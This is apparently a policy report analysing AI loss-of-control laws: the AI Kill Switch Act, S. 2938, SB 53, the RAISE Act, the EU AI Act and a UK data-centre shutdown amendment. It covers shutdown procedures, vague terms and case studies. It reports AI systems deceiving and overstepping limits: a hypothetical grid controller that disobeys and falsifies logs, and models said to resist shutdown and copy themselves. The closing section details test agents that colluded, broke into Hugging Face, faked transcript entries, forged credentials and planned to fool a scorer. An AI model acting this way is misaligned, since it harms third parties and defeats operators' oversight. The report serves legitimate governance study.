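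This is the most dangerous of the five cases, and S. 2938 covers it in two ways. The system has disobeyed an instruction, and the false log is scheming behavior if its purpose was to deceive. Even if the error in the log was accidental, the system would still have disobeyed the instruction.

The system may not meet the Kill Switch bill's goal test here. The developer intended it to hold the voltage steady, so it has arguably pursued an intended goal by unacceptable means. To show that the test is met, a regulator would have to describe the goal more precisely, as keeping the voltage steady in defiance of the operator. The provision on concealment avoids this problem because it doesn't require an unintended goal, and the false log hides the system's actions from a monitoring mechanism. But if the system lied only in its reply and kept an accurate log, that provision might not apply, since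 an operator is a person and not a "mechanism".

Under SB 53, the deception has to be directed at the developer. A false reply to the control-room operator does not count. A false log would count only if the system used it to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring and the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the capacitors injured the technician, the developer might still have a critical safety incident, but only if a user's loss of control counts. If the technician finished the job unharmed, the system's lie to the control room would probably not be an incident under SB 53, the only one of these laws now in force.

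## What must happen after a system refuses or escapes control?

Of the American bills described so far, the AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed procedure for an AI system that resists shutdown or escapes control. California and New York require reports of serious incidents but give their officials no power to order a shutdown. In June 2026, a group of British MPs proposed a power to shut down whole data centres.

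The Kill Switch provisions described here come from sponsor Rep. Ted Lieu's draft of 13 July 2026. He introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast gives the same thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum penalties for the introduced version. If the bill lapses when this Congress ends, Lieu will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will hold the majority from January.

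### Whom the bill covers

The bill's thresholds of more than $100 million in computing power and at least $500 million in yearly revenue exclude almost all the software that runs pumps, valves and switches. If renting an AI chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million hours, or about 5,700 chips running for a year. A supplier might train a pump controller on eight chips in a week, for less than $3,000. Many industrial controllers need no training because they follow rules that an engineer wrote.

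The company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A supplier that installs its controller on a computer inside the plant arguably doesn't do this. A supplier that builds its controller on a large model could meet the computing test, but few would earn $500 million from the product.

The revenue test may also exempt new models, because it counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if "such technology" means that particular model, its developer would have no duties for it until January 2028. By then the developer might have replaced it. A court could instead read "technology" to mean a whole family of models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify the meaning when updating the definitions.

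### The procedure, step by step

To meet the requirement for a shutdown capability, a covered company must be able to stop the model's inference (the computing that produces its outputs), cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. Stopping inference would also stop an AI agent that the company itself was running, which cutting off users would not do. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require the company to practise one, though the Secretary could perhaps add both requirements by rule.

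A company has 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, after becoming aware of it. The Secretary can subpoena documents and testimony before the report arrives, but the government may not know that an incident has occurred. Fifteen days is also a long time for a model to keep running after it has resisted a shutdown.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. Even strong evidence that a model will resist shutdown in the future would not be enough. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The bill doesn't specify how strong the evidence of an incident must be.

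The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. If the model had hidden its actions while working for one customer, suspending that account might be enough. If it was copying itself onto outside servers, the Secretary could justify shutting it down at once.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how it ran, as soon as practicable. Investigators can then run the model again to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and the company can restore the service if the fault is elsewhere. The stored weights would still be a target for theft, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

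The company must also notify operators and users, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this. Inspectors can easily check that the public service no longer responds, but confirming that no copy is running on a forgotten research server is much harder.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. It also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The court has no deadline for its decision, and the bill does not specify when an order ends if nobody overturns it.

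The Secretary may impose penalties after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, taking account of the company's culpability, record and good faith. The ordinary maximum of $2 million a day would be severe for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would take in about $137 million a day, so even the $20 million maximum for defying an emergency order would cost it far less than obeying. The more serious threat to such a company is a court order compelling it to obey, which the Attorney General can seek if the Secretary refers the case.

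The bill makes an exception for a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days, which is sensible for a late form or a faulty log. But if a company tried to shut a model down and the mechanism failed because of a bug, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix the bug without violating the law. The Secretary would probably reply that the exception was not meant to cover failures during an emergency, though the text does not exclude such failures.

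### Reporting deadlines in other laws

California's SB 53 also sets a 15-day deadline, but the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the developer of a high-risk system two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It is the only deadline of the four that depends on damage to infrastructure.

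| Instrument | What the developer or company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill; in House committee in late November |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in urgent cases | In force |
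| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 days for a death, or 2 days for serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption | National regulator | In force; in practice, applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. If a model openly ignored a shutdown instruction but hurt nobody, the Kill Switch bill would require a report, but probably neither state law would. But the Kill Switch bill excludes any technology that the company does not offer to others, while SB 53 covers incidents that arise from a developer's own use of a model.

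Even a 24-hour deadline is slow for a water or power system. As the dispute over SB 1011 showed, California's utilities already have to report certain serious incidents within two hours during working hours. The slower AI deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency. A developer may need several days to work out whether a model hid something or a log failed.

In late June 2026, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, the Kill Switch bill's Republican co-sponsor, introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

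### A water utility loses its model

Suppose a private water utility uses a large hosted model to schedule its pumps and set its chlorine dose. The model's developer discovers that the model hid some of its actions from a monitoring mechanism while working for another customer, a bank. This is a covered incident, and at 2 a.m. the Secretary orders the developer to shut the model down.

The developer has to notify users only "to the extent practicable", so the utility might not learn of the shutdown until the model stops answering. The town's storage tank holds eight hours of supply. If the pumps stop along with the model, the tank could be empty by 10 a.m. If the pumps stay at their last setting, the chlorine feed keeps adding the amount that suited the low flow at night. When people wake up and the flow doubles, each litre gets half the intended dose. The shutdown would put people at risk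 even though the model had done nothing wrong at the water plant.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about continuity for businesses that depend on a model. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the Secretary to consider a graduated set of measures when writing the shutdown rules:

- Throttling limits how fast or how often the model can work. If the utility got an answer every 15 minutes and not every minute, the tank would be fine, because it fills and empties over hours. The chlorine dose could be wrong for up to a quarter of an hour.
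- The developer could disable one capability, such as sending commands to equipment. The model would still recommend pump settings, and a control-room operator would decide whether to use them.
- The developer could move the utility to an earlier version of the model. This could be quick, but the earlier version might have the same fault, since developers often build one version from another.
- The utility's operation could go over to a backup system, such as a conventional controller that adjusts the chlorine in proportion to the flow.

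A backup controller is the best answer for a water plant, but the bill cannot guarantee that one exists. Its duties fall on the developer, while the utility owns the controller and employs the people who know how to use it. The rules could require the developer to be able to hand over an operation, and the developer might then refuse to serve a utility that had no fallback. Montana's SB 212, as introduced, would have addressed this directly by requiring the infrastructure operator to keep a fallback and test it every year.

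The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure", but the bill imposes this duty only for writing rules, not for issuing emergency orders. An emergency action must be proportionate to the incident, which is not the same as weighing the harm a shutdown would do. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the infrastructure test to emergency orders too, although a careful Secretary would surely ask who depended on the model before switching it off.

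Under the bill, only the company that receives the order can petition for reconsideration, so the utility cannot. If the developer filed at the end of its 48 hours and the Secretary took the full five days to answer, the utility could be without the model for a week before it learned the result. It would need enough staff to run the plant by hand day and night for that long.

A shutdown mechanism can also do harm if the wrong people control it. In a Commons debate in June 2026, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Whoever controlled the switches could potentially have stopped whole public transport networks. Likewise, hackers who gained access to an AI company's shutdown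 controls could cut off every utility that used its model. The Kill Switch bill doesn't specify how companies must protect those controls.

### When copies of the weights are public

The procedure assumes that the company still controls the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download them and run the model without the developer's servers. An order could make the developer stop its own service and perhaps take down the download page, but it would not affect copies that other people already had.

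The developer often could not warn these users, because it may not know who they are. The bill also wouldn't cover most of them, since a person or company that runs a copy privately doesn't earn $500 million by offering it to others. A large cloud company that sold access to the model might meet the thresholds, and the Secretary could then order that company to stop its service too, but its customers could move to a smaller host or a private server.

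If the water utility ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, an order to the developer would not interrupt the water supply. But if the model had a dangerous fault, the government could not use the bill to make the utility stop using it, and the utility might not hear about the fault.

The bill recognises the issue only indirectly, by requiring the Secretary to consider how companies make model weights available when updating the definitions. That could lead to special rules for developers who publish weights, but a rule cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A government that wanted to control such models would have to act before publication. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued for passing the bill this year by pointing to what "closed-weight models", the kind the bill can reach, were already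 doing.

A model with secret weights can cause a similar problem if someone steals it or it copies itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. Under the bill, a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights could count as a covered incident, so the Secretary could act before any copy existed. The Secretary would have to issue the order quickly, and the 15-day reporting deadline does not help.

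### The British proposal to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system used or deployed by one. The amendment, new clause 12, is set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It had eleven other sponsors, including Conservatives and a Plaid Cymru MP.

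The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important network or information system, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The listed risks included large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. The AI did not have to disobey anyone, so a criminal who used an obedient model to attack the water network could have triggered the power.

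The clause had no thresholds for computing cost or revenue, so it could have applied to a small model or a downloaded copy of a large one, as long as the system ran in a British data centre and was available to many people or to providers of essential services. It could not have applied to a copy on a server abroad.

It also covered several matters that the Kill Switch bill leaves open. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises and complete a review before resuming operations. Failing to do so would have been a crime. The Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament reasons within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. If ministers used the related enforcement powers, such as closing premises, the High Court could have cancelled the requirements or ordered compensation.

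The clause's weakness is that a data centre may serve thousands of customers unconnected to the emergency. During the debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited an estimate by the competition regulator that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Closing one of their sites to stop a single model might disrupt hospitals and tax offices. The clause allowed ministers to target the AI system alone, but did not require them to try that before closing the data centre.

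Parliament does not appear to have adopted the clause. The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026 and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs rejected one, which called for a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77. This suggests that an amendment without government support had little chance. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a House of Lords version dated 17 June.

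### Graduated power and government overreach

Lieu mainly argues that the American government already shuts down AI models, but with the wrong tools. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive after concluding that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, and the models went offline. Lieu wrote that officials had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". In the British debate, Onwurah cited foreign nationals' loss of access to one of the models as a reason to worry about depending on American technology.

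Lieu is right that a government should set its procedure before an emergency. A Secretary who can suspend one account or disable one capability is less likely to cut off a water utility because of an incident at a bank. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, also argues that companies with good controls will be able to deploy AI faster and in more demanding markets.

But the bill would probably not have covered the June case, because an order requires a covered incident that has already occurred, and weak safeguards are not one. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) nevertheless describes the bill as an answer to deployed models with "insufficient guardrails". One supporter also describes a power to act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but in the draft such a risk matters only for the graduated measures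 that the Secretary must consider including in the rules. If Commerce faced the same situation after the bill passed, it might well use export controls again.

A Secretary who used this power would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, consult two other officials, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company challenged it. Critics worry that officials would use the power too freely, but *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) exaggerates when it says the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim".

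The fear is still reasonable, because Congress and the courts would get involved only after the shutdown. The official who issued the order also decides the petition against it, and a company could lose weeks of business before a court ruled. Freedom of information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill, so the public might never learn what the model had done.

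An order may include suspending any user account the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. After an incident at a bank, for example, a Secretary might try to suspend the account of a newspaper that had nothing to do with the incident. A court would probably find this disproportionate, but the newspaper could not petition under the bill and would have to rely on the AI company to object. Congress could limit suspensions to accounts connected with the incident, and could make every order expire after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh reasons. Neither change would slow the first response to a real emergency.

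## Are the key terms clear enough to enforce?

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a model's shutdown because of what it did in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary could fine a company that defied the order up to $20 million a day. American courts can strike down laws that are too vague, but they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, so most of the undefined terms in these bills would probably survive. Proving that a company had broken a rule that relies on these terms would often be harder than defending the terms in court.

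### The void-for-vagueness doctrine

The US Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have concluded that a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and set standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Standards are needed because, as the Seventh Circuit explained in *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982), a vague statute lets officials make decisions when they enforce it that the legislature should have made beforehand.

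In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the leading case on vagueness in business rules, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes had sued before the village fined it. The Court held that such a challenge succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications. It found the ordinance clear enough to cover this shop, which had displayed its pipes close to a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*.

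The decision also explained why some laws must be clearer than others. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes a scale on which courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and more lenient with civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require a guilty state of mind. Businesses get less protection from vague laws because they are more likely to know what the law requires and can ask the regulator if they don't.

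U.S. courts can strike down a vague term that could send someone to prison, as the Supreme Court did in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal gun possession by anyone with three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes that used explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. To apply that last clause, which the Court struck down, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and decide whether it was risky enough. *Johnson* was the Court's fifth case about the clause.

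In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause that could lead to deportation, which is a civil matter. Four justices thought deportation was severe enough to require the standard for criminal laws. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should be held to a lower standard.

Courts might therefore review a law with a very large civil fine more strictly than they review most civil laws. In *Hoffman Estates*, the maximum fine was only $500 for each day of a violation, but the village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", though the ordinance still passed the stricter test. The Supreme Court also held in *Johnson* that a vague law is not constitutional merely because some conduct clearly violates it. The Court had earlier struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging $1,000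 for a pound of sugar would clearly be unreasonable.

### "High-stakes context"

The justices in *Johnson* objected to courts applying phrases such as "substantial risk" to an imaginary crime, but not to something that actually happened. Their objection also rested on a list of examples that had too little in common. Quoting an earlier dissent, the Court observed that "shades of red" is clear enough alone but becomes confusing after "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue".

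The Kill Switch bill does better on both points. The U.S. House of Representatives text concerns a real event, and "another high-stakes context" follows a single example, critical infrastructure, which has a statutory definition. A court would normally use that example to interpret the general phrase, asking whether a failure could do damage on a similar scale. A system that sets drug doses across a hospital network would probably qualify, and one that books restaurant tables would not. A system that manages a pension fund is a hard case, but even clear laws have hard cases, and a court would very likely uphold the phrase.

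The catch-all in S. 2938, for behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", is less clear. The six behaviours listed before it range from breaking any operating rule to subverting a shutdown, so they give little guidance on what else it covers. However, nobody could be fined merely because a loss-of-control scenario had occurred, so a company would have little to challenge.

### "Intended goal"

The Kill Switch bill's test of an unintended goal carries a greater risk of arbitrary enforcement than of failing to give fair notice. A developer knows better than anyone what it intended, but the bill does not settle how precisely to describe a goal, so officials could describe a favoured company's goals broadly and a disliked company's narrowly.

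A court would probably still uphold the term. Judges routinely infer intentions from documents and conduct, and the bill fines companies for failing to report, obey an order or maintain a shutdown capability, not for the unintended goal itself. The reporting deadline starts only when the company "becomes aware" of a covered incident, so a company that honestly believed its model was pursuing an intended goal could argue that it was never aware of one. This makes the rule fairer, but it also rewards companies that do not look closely.

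A company can use lack of notice as a defence without asking a court to strike down the law. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of one of its own rules, but cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the company could not have known about that reading. The same court would review emergency orders under the Kill Switch bill, so an order based on a surprising view of what a developer "intended" might fail even if the courts upheld the statute.

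### "Meaningful human oversight"

"Meaningful" is a matter of degree, like "substantial", so a court would probably accept it too. California's SB 53 uses the term only in connection with cyberattacks and acts that resemble serious crimes, and a developer in that situation would rarely doubt that something had gone wrong. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator specify the level of oversight before anyone had to comply. If the regulator required two engineers to approve each training run, for example, the requirement would have little vagueness.

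The phrase is harder to enforce than to defend. If one person approved 2,000 of the voltage system's changes in a shift and rejected three, each side could find an expert to support its view of whether this was meaningful. The four conditions that a Senate committee cut from SB 1011 would have given a court facts to check, such as whether the reviewer had enough time. Without conditions like these, a regulator would probably win only easy cases, such as one in which nobody was watching the system.

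### Where prison raises the bar

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would face the strictest review because its penalties for individuals include up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A state-of-mind requirement helps a law survive review, but requiring only recklessness helps less than requiring intent, because a researcher could commit the crime by ignoring a risk that a system had a banned trait.

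Some of the bill's terms are open to the vagueness objection that succeeded in *Johnson*. To decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence, a judge would have to imagine how today's system might develop into one that does not exist, and then decide how likely that development must be. The definition of superintelligence also covers a system that people can "easily" modify to match human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, but the same modification could take an afternoon or a year depending on the engineer.

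The first trait on the bill's list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in research. Reason points out that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly". Another listed trait, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), is the capacity to deceive humans, which, read literally, includes the ability to bluff at poker.

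The words in the poker example are clear enough but cover too much. Congress can ban a lot if it does so clearly. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate AI research, so a court might find that part of the law clear as applied to the leading developers. A court is more likely to reject "could lead to" and "greatly accelerate", and it could strike out those words while leaving the rest of the list in force.

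### Who fills in the meaning

In Hoffman Estates, the village attorney wrote guidelines on which papers, pipes and clips needed a licence. The Supreme Court noted that in economic regulation, agency rules are often enough to clarify an uncertain standard. A business could also ask the village for an interpretive rule, though none had yet done so.

Federal agencies now have less power to settle what a statute means. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. But Congress can still give an agency the power to define a particular term. A court then checks that the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

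The Kill Switch bill would let the Secretary redefine "covered entity" and "covered technology" by rule, but not "loss-of-control scenario" or "high-stakes context", which are used to define incidents. If the Secretary issued guidance that hospitals are a high-stakes context, a court could disagree. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards within 180 days, but these would cover how to shut a system down, not which events count as incidents. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence extending the rulemaking power to the incident definitions.

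Courts can settle the remaining questions, but only when someone brings a case. Judges spent years applying the clause in *Johnson*, with far more cases than AI incidents are likely to produce, and still could not agree on how to do it.

### Standards and guidelines in the EU

The EU relies more on technical standards. European standards bodies write specifications called harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. For Article 14, a harmonised standard could turn "appropriate and proportionate" oversight into a list of design features and checks.

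The standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the AI Act's standards. They planned to cover human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. The first draft standard went out for public comment in October 2025, but it covered quality management, not human oversight. These delays were a major reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027.

The Act also tells the Commission to write guidelines on applying a group of requirements that includes Article 14, but sets no deadline for them. It did set a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which the Commission missed too. Guidelines show how the Commission reads the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A standard is more useful to a developer because a system that meets it is presumed to comply, although a regulator can still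 try to show that a particular system falls short.

| Term | Who could clarify it before a dispute | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered entity", "covered technology" (Kill Switch bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, by rule | Strong, within the power that Congress gave |
| "High-stakes context", "goal" (Kill Switch bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security, by guidance | Only as persuasive as the reasoning |
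| "Meaningful human oversight" (SAFE AI Act draft) | Federal centre for AI standards, by specifying levels | Strong, within the power that Congress gave |
| "Appropriate and proportionate" (AI Act, Article 14) | European standards bodies | Presumption that the system complies |
| "Appropriate and proportionate" (AI Act, Article 14) | European Commission, by guidelines | Not binding |

### How long a definition can take

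The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) shows how slow an agency can be to define a law's key terms. Congress required companies in critical infrastructure to report a serious cyberattack within 72 hours, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and attacks the requirement covered. The duty to report would start only when the agency's final rule took effect.

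The agency published its proposal in April 2024, two years after the law passed, and gave the public 90 days to comment. The proposal covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, and many companies objected that it was too broad and duplicated other reporting rules. It was also hard to tell when an incident becomes "substantial". Taking a water utility's billing website offline for an hour is a nuisance, but a similar attack on the network that controls the pumps could be an emergency. The deadline for the final rule passed in October 2025. In June 2026, Khan wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

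The Kill Switch bill would give the same agency 90 days to write its rules, the same length as CIRCIA's comment period alone. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the agency took as long as it had already spent on CIRCIA when Khan wrote, companies would start reporting in about April 2031. The agency would probably finish much sooner, since the bill covers a handful of companies and already defines a covered incident. But no company would have to report anything under the bill until the rule took effect. The emergency power would not have to wait for a rule, so the Secretary could order a shutdown before having any right to be told about incidents.

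Khan's main concern is that Congress could override state laws before federal definitions exist. She examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 to replace them. The framework leaves "severe risk" undefined, even though its duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on the term, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. A ban on state rules can take effect at once, while the federal definitions could take years. California's SB 53 has gaps, but developers can already look up its definitions. Congress could avoid the problem by keeping each state law in force until the federal rule that replaces it is ready.

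### The case for broad standards and for precise rules

Lawyers call a requirement to stop a system "promptly" a standard, because whoever applies it decides what counts as prompt. A requirement to stop it within 30 seconds is a rule, since the limit is fixed in advance.

The Kill Switch bill's threshold of $100 million in computing power shows why legislators might prefer standards. If the cost of training halves, a model that would have cost $120 million costs $60 million and falls outside the bill, although it is just as capable. A developer could also keep a model's cost to $99 million to stay under the threshold. A standard that covered models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" would be much harder to avoid and would not need updating every year.

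On the other hand, a developer can check a $100 million threshold against its own accounts before it starts training. The result is the same for any two developers with the same training costs, whichever official applies the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* defends thresholds in AI law as useful and necessary, even if imperfect. This is right for deciding whom a law covers, because a small company should not need a lawyer to find out that the law does not apply to it.

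The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* criticizes a federal proposal that would require AI developers to prevent "foreseeable harm". It calls the phrase "dangerously vague" and predicts that regulators and trial lawyers will interpret it to suit their own priorities. The objection goes too far, since courts have used foreseeability in negligence cases for more than a century. But they worked out its meaning in thousands of cases about accidents involving cars, machines and wet floors, and they have no comparable body of cases on AI that resists its operators.

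Precision does not guarantee a sensible rule either. SB 1011's original approval requirement was perfectly clear, and it caught the automatic recloser.

In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better for situations that come up often. His argument applies well to human control of AI. Operators in a control room may override a system every day, so it is worth specifying in advance who is allowed to do so and how quickly the system must respond. Models rarely escape their developers' control, and the next case may not resemble the last, so a broad standard makes more sense there.

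### Combining the two

Most of these laws mix rules and standards. They often state a broad duty and then list examples, as the Kill Switch bill does for loss-of-control scenarios. In each of the bill's examples, a system goes beyond what people have authorised. The examples would be more useful if the bill specified whether each one counts as a loss-of-control scenario by itself or only when the system also pursues an unintended goal.

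A list of exclusions may help more. The Kill Switch bill already excludes events in structured testing. It could also exclude safety refusals that the developer documented before release and delays that a system needs to reach a safe state. Regulators would then not have to argue about the most common harmless cases.

For shutdowns, a law could require a system to stop "promptly" and treat a stop as prompt if the system reaches a safe state within a time that its developer filed in advance. Suppose the developer of the voltage system files a limit of 30 seconds. If the system takes 20 seconds to finish a switching sequence, it has complied, and nobody needs to debate whether the delay was "interference". If it keeps running for five minutes, the developer has to show that five minutes was prompt.

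The weakness is that a cautious developer would file a limit of ten minutes. The infrastructure operator could refuse to buy such a system, but may have few suppliers. A regulator would therefore need the power to reject a limit that is too long for the equipment.

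## Do recorded incidents and experiments meet the legal definitions?

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They disobeyed their instructions and faked some of their records, so the break-in fits several of the legal definitions. The AI Kill Switch Act might still not cover it, because the agents were taking a test. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations' systems during tests, but Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, so it is harder to show that they disobeyed anyone. Shutdown experiments come closest to the bill's wording on interference, but they took place in laboratory settings.

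### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can hack. Each agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals of hacking requests to measure their full hacking ability.

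METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be hacked in the specified way. Many agents that received one of these unintentionally impossible tasks started looking for a way to cheat.

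OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

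Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent decided not to take part, and a few held back from particular steps, but METR found none that tried to alert a person.

### Which definitions the break-in meets

The break-in is a loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which requires only one of seven behaviours. The agents acted contrary to the instruction about which vulnerability to use and went far beyond the scope OpenAI had intended.

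The Kill Switch bill's criterion of an unintended goal is harder to apply, because OpenAI and METR describe the agents' purpose differently. In July, OpenAI said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI intended the agents to find solutions but not to fool the scorer, so the bill would give a developer a reason to prefer OpenAI's description.

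Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat. One agreed to end its run early for an experiment, although it had a very large budget left. This is good evidence of an unintended goal, because an agent that gives up its task is no longer trying to complete it. A company can want its agents to cooperate on their work without wanting them to cooperate on cheating, so OpenAI would not refute this evidence by replying that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

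Concealment is probably easier to prove. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked entries, where the record showed one command and the system ran another. All the examples it found were small tests. The agents were preparing to fool an automatic scorer they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so a lawyer could argue that there was no mechanism for the agents to hide their actions from. But the transcripts were real, and investigators later relied on them. Agents also frequently planned ways around automatic security checks at both companies.

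The term "scheming behavior" in S. 2938 fits less well, because it means deceiving "human designers or operators". METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. In the clearest cases, the agents put harmless-looking labels on malicious changes to the systems of Hugging Face, which had neither designed nor operated the agents.

California's SB 53 was in force at the time, and its provision on deceiving the developer may apply. OpenAI reports that agents forged credentials to take administrator control of one of its internal services. The provision excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on target programs, not on OpenAI. The provision also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to judge. Hundreds of agents worked together to break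 into a company, which is serious evidence of that risk, but OpenAI could answer that the models lacked the safeguards it uses in its products.

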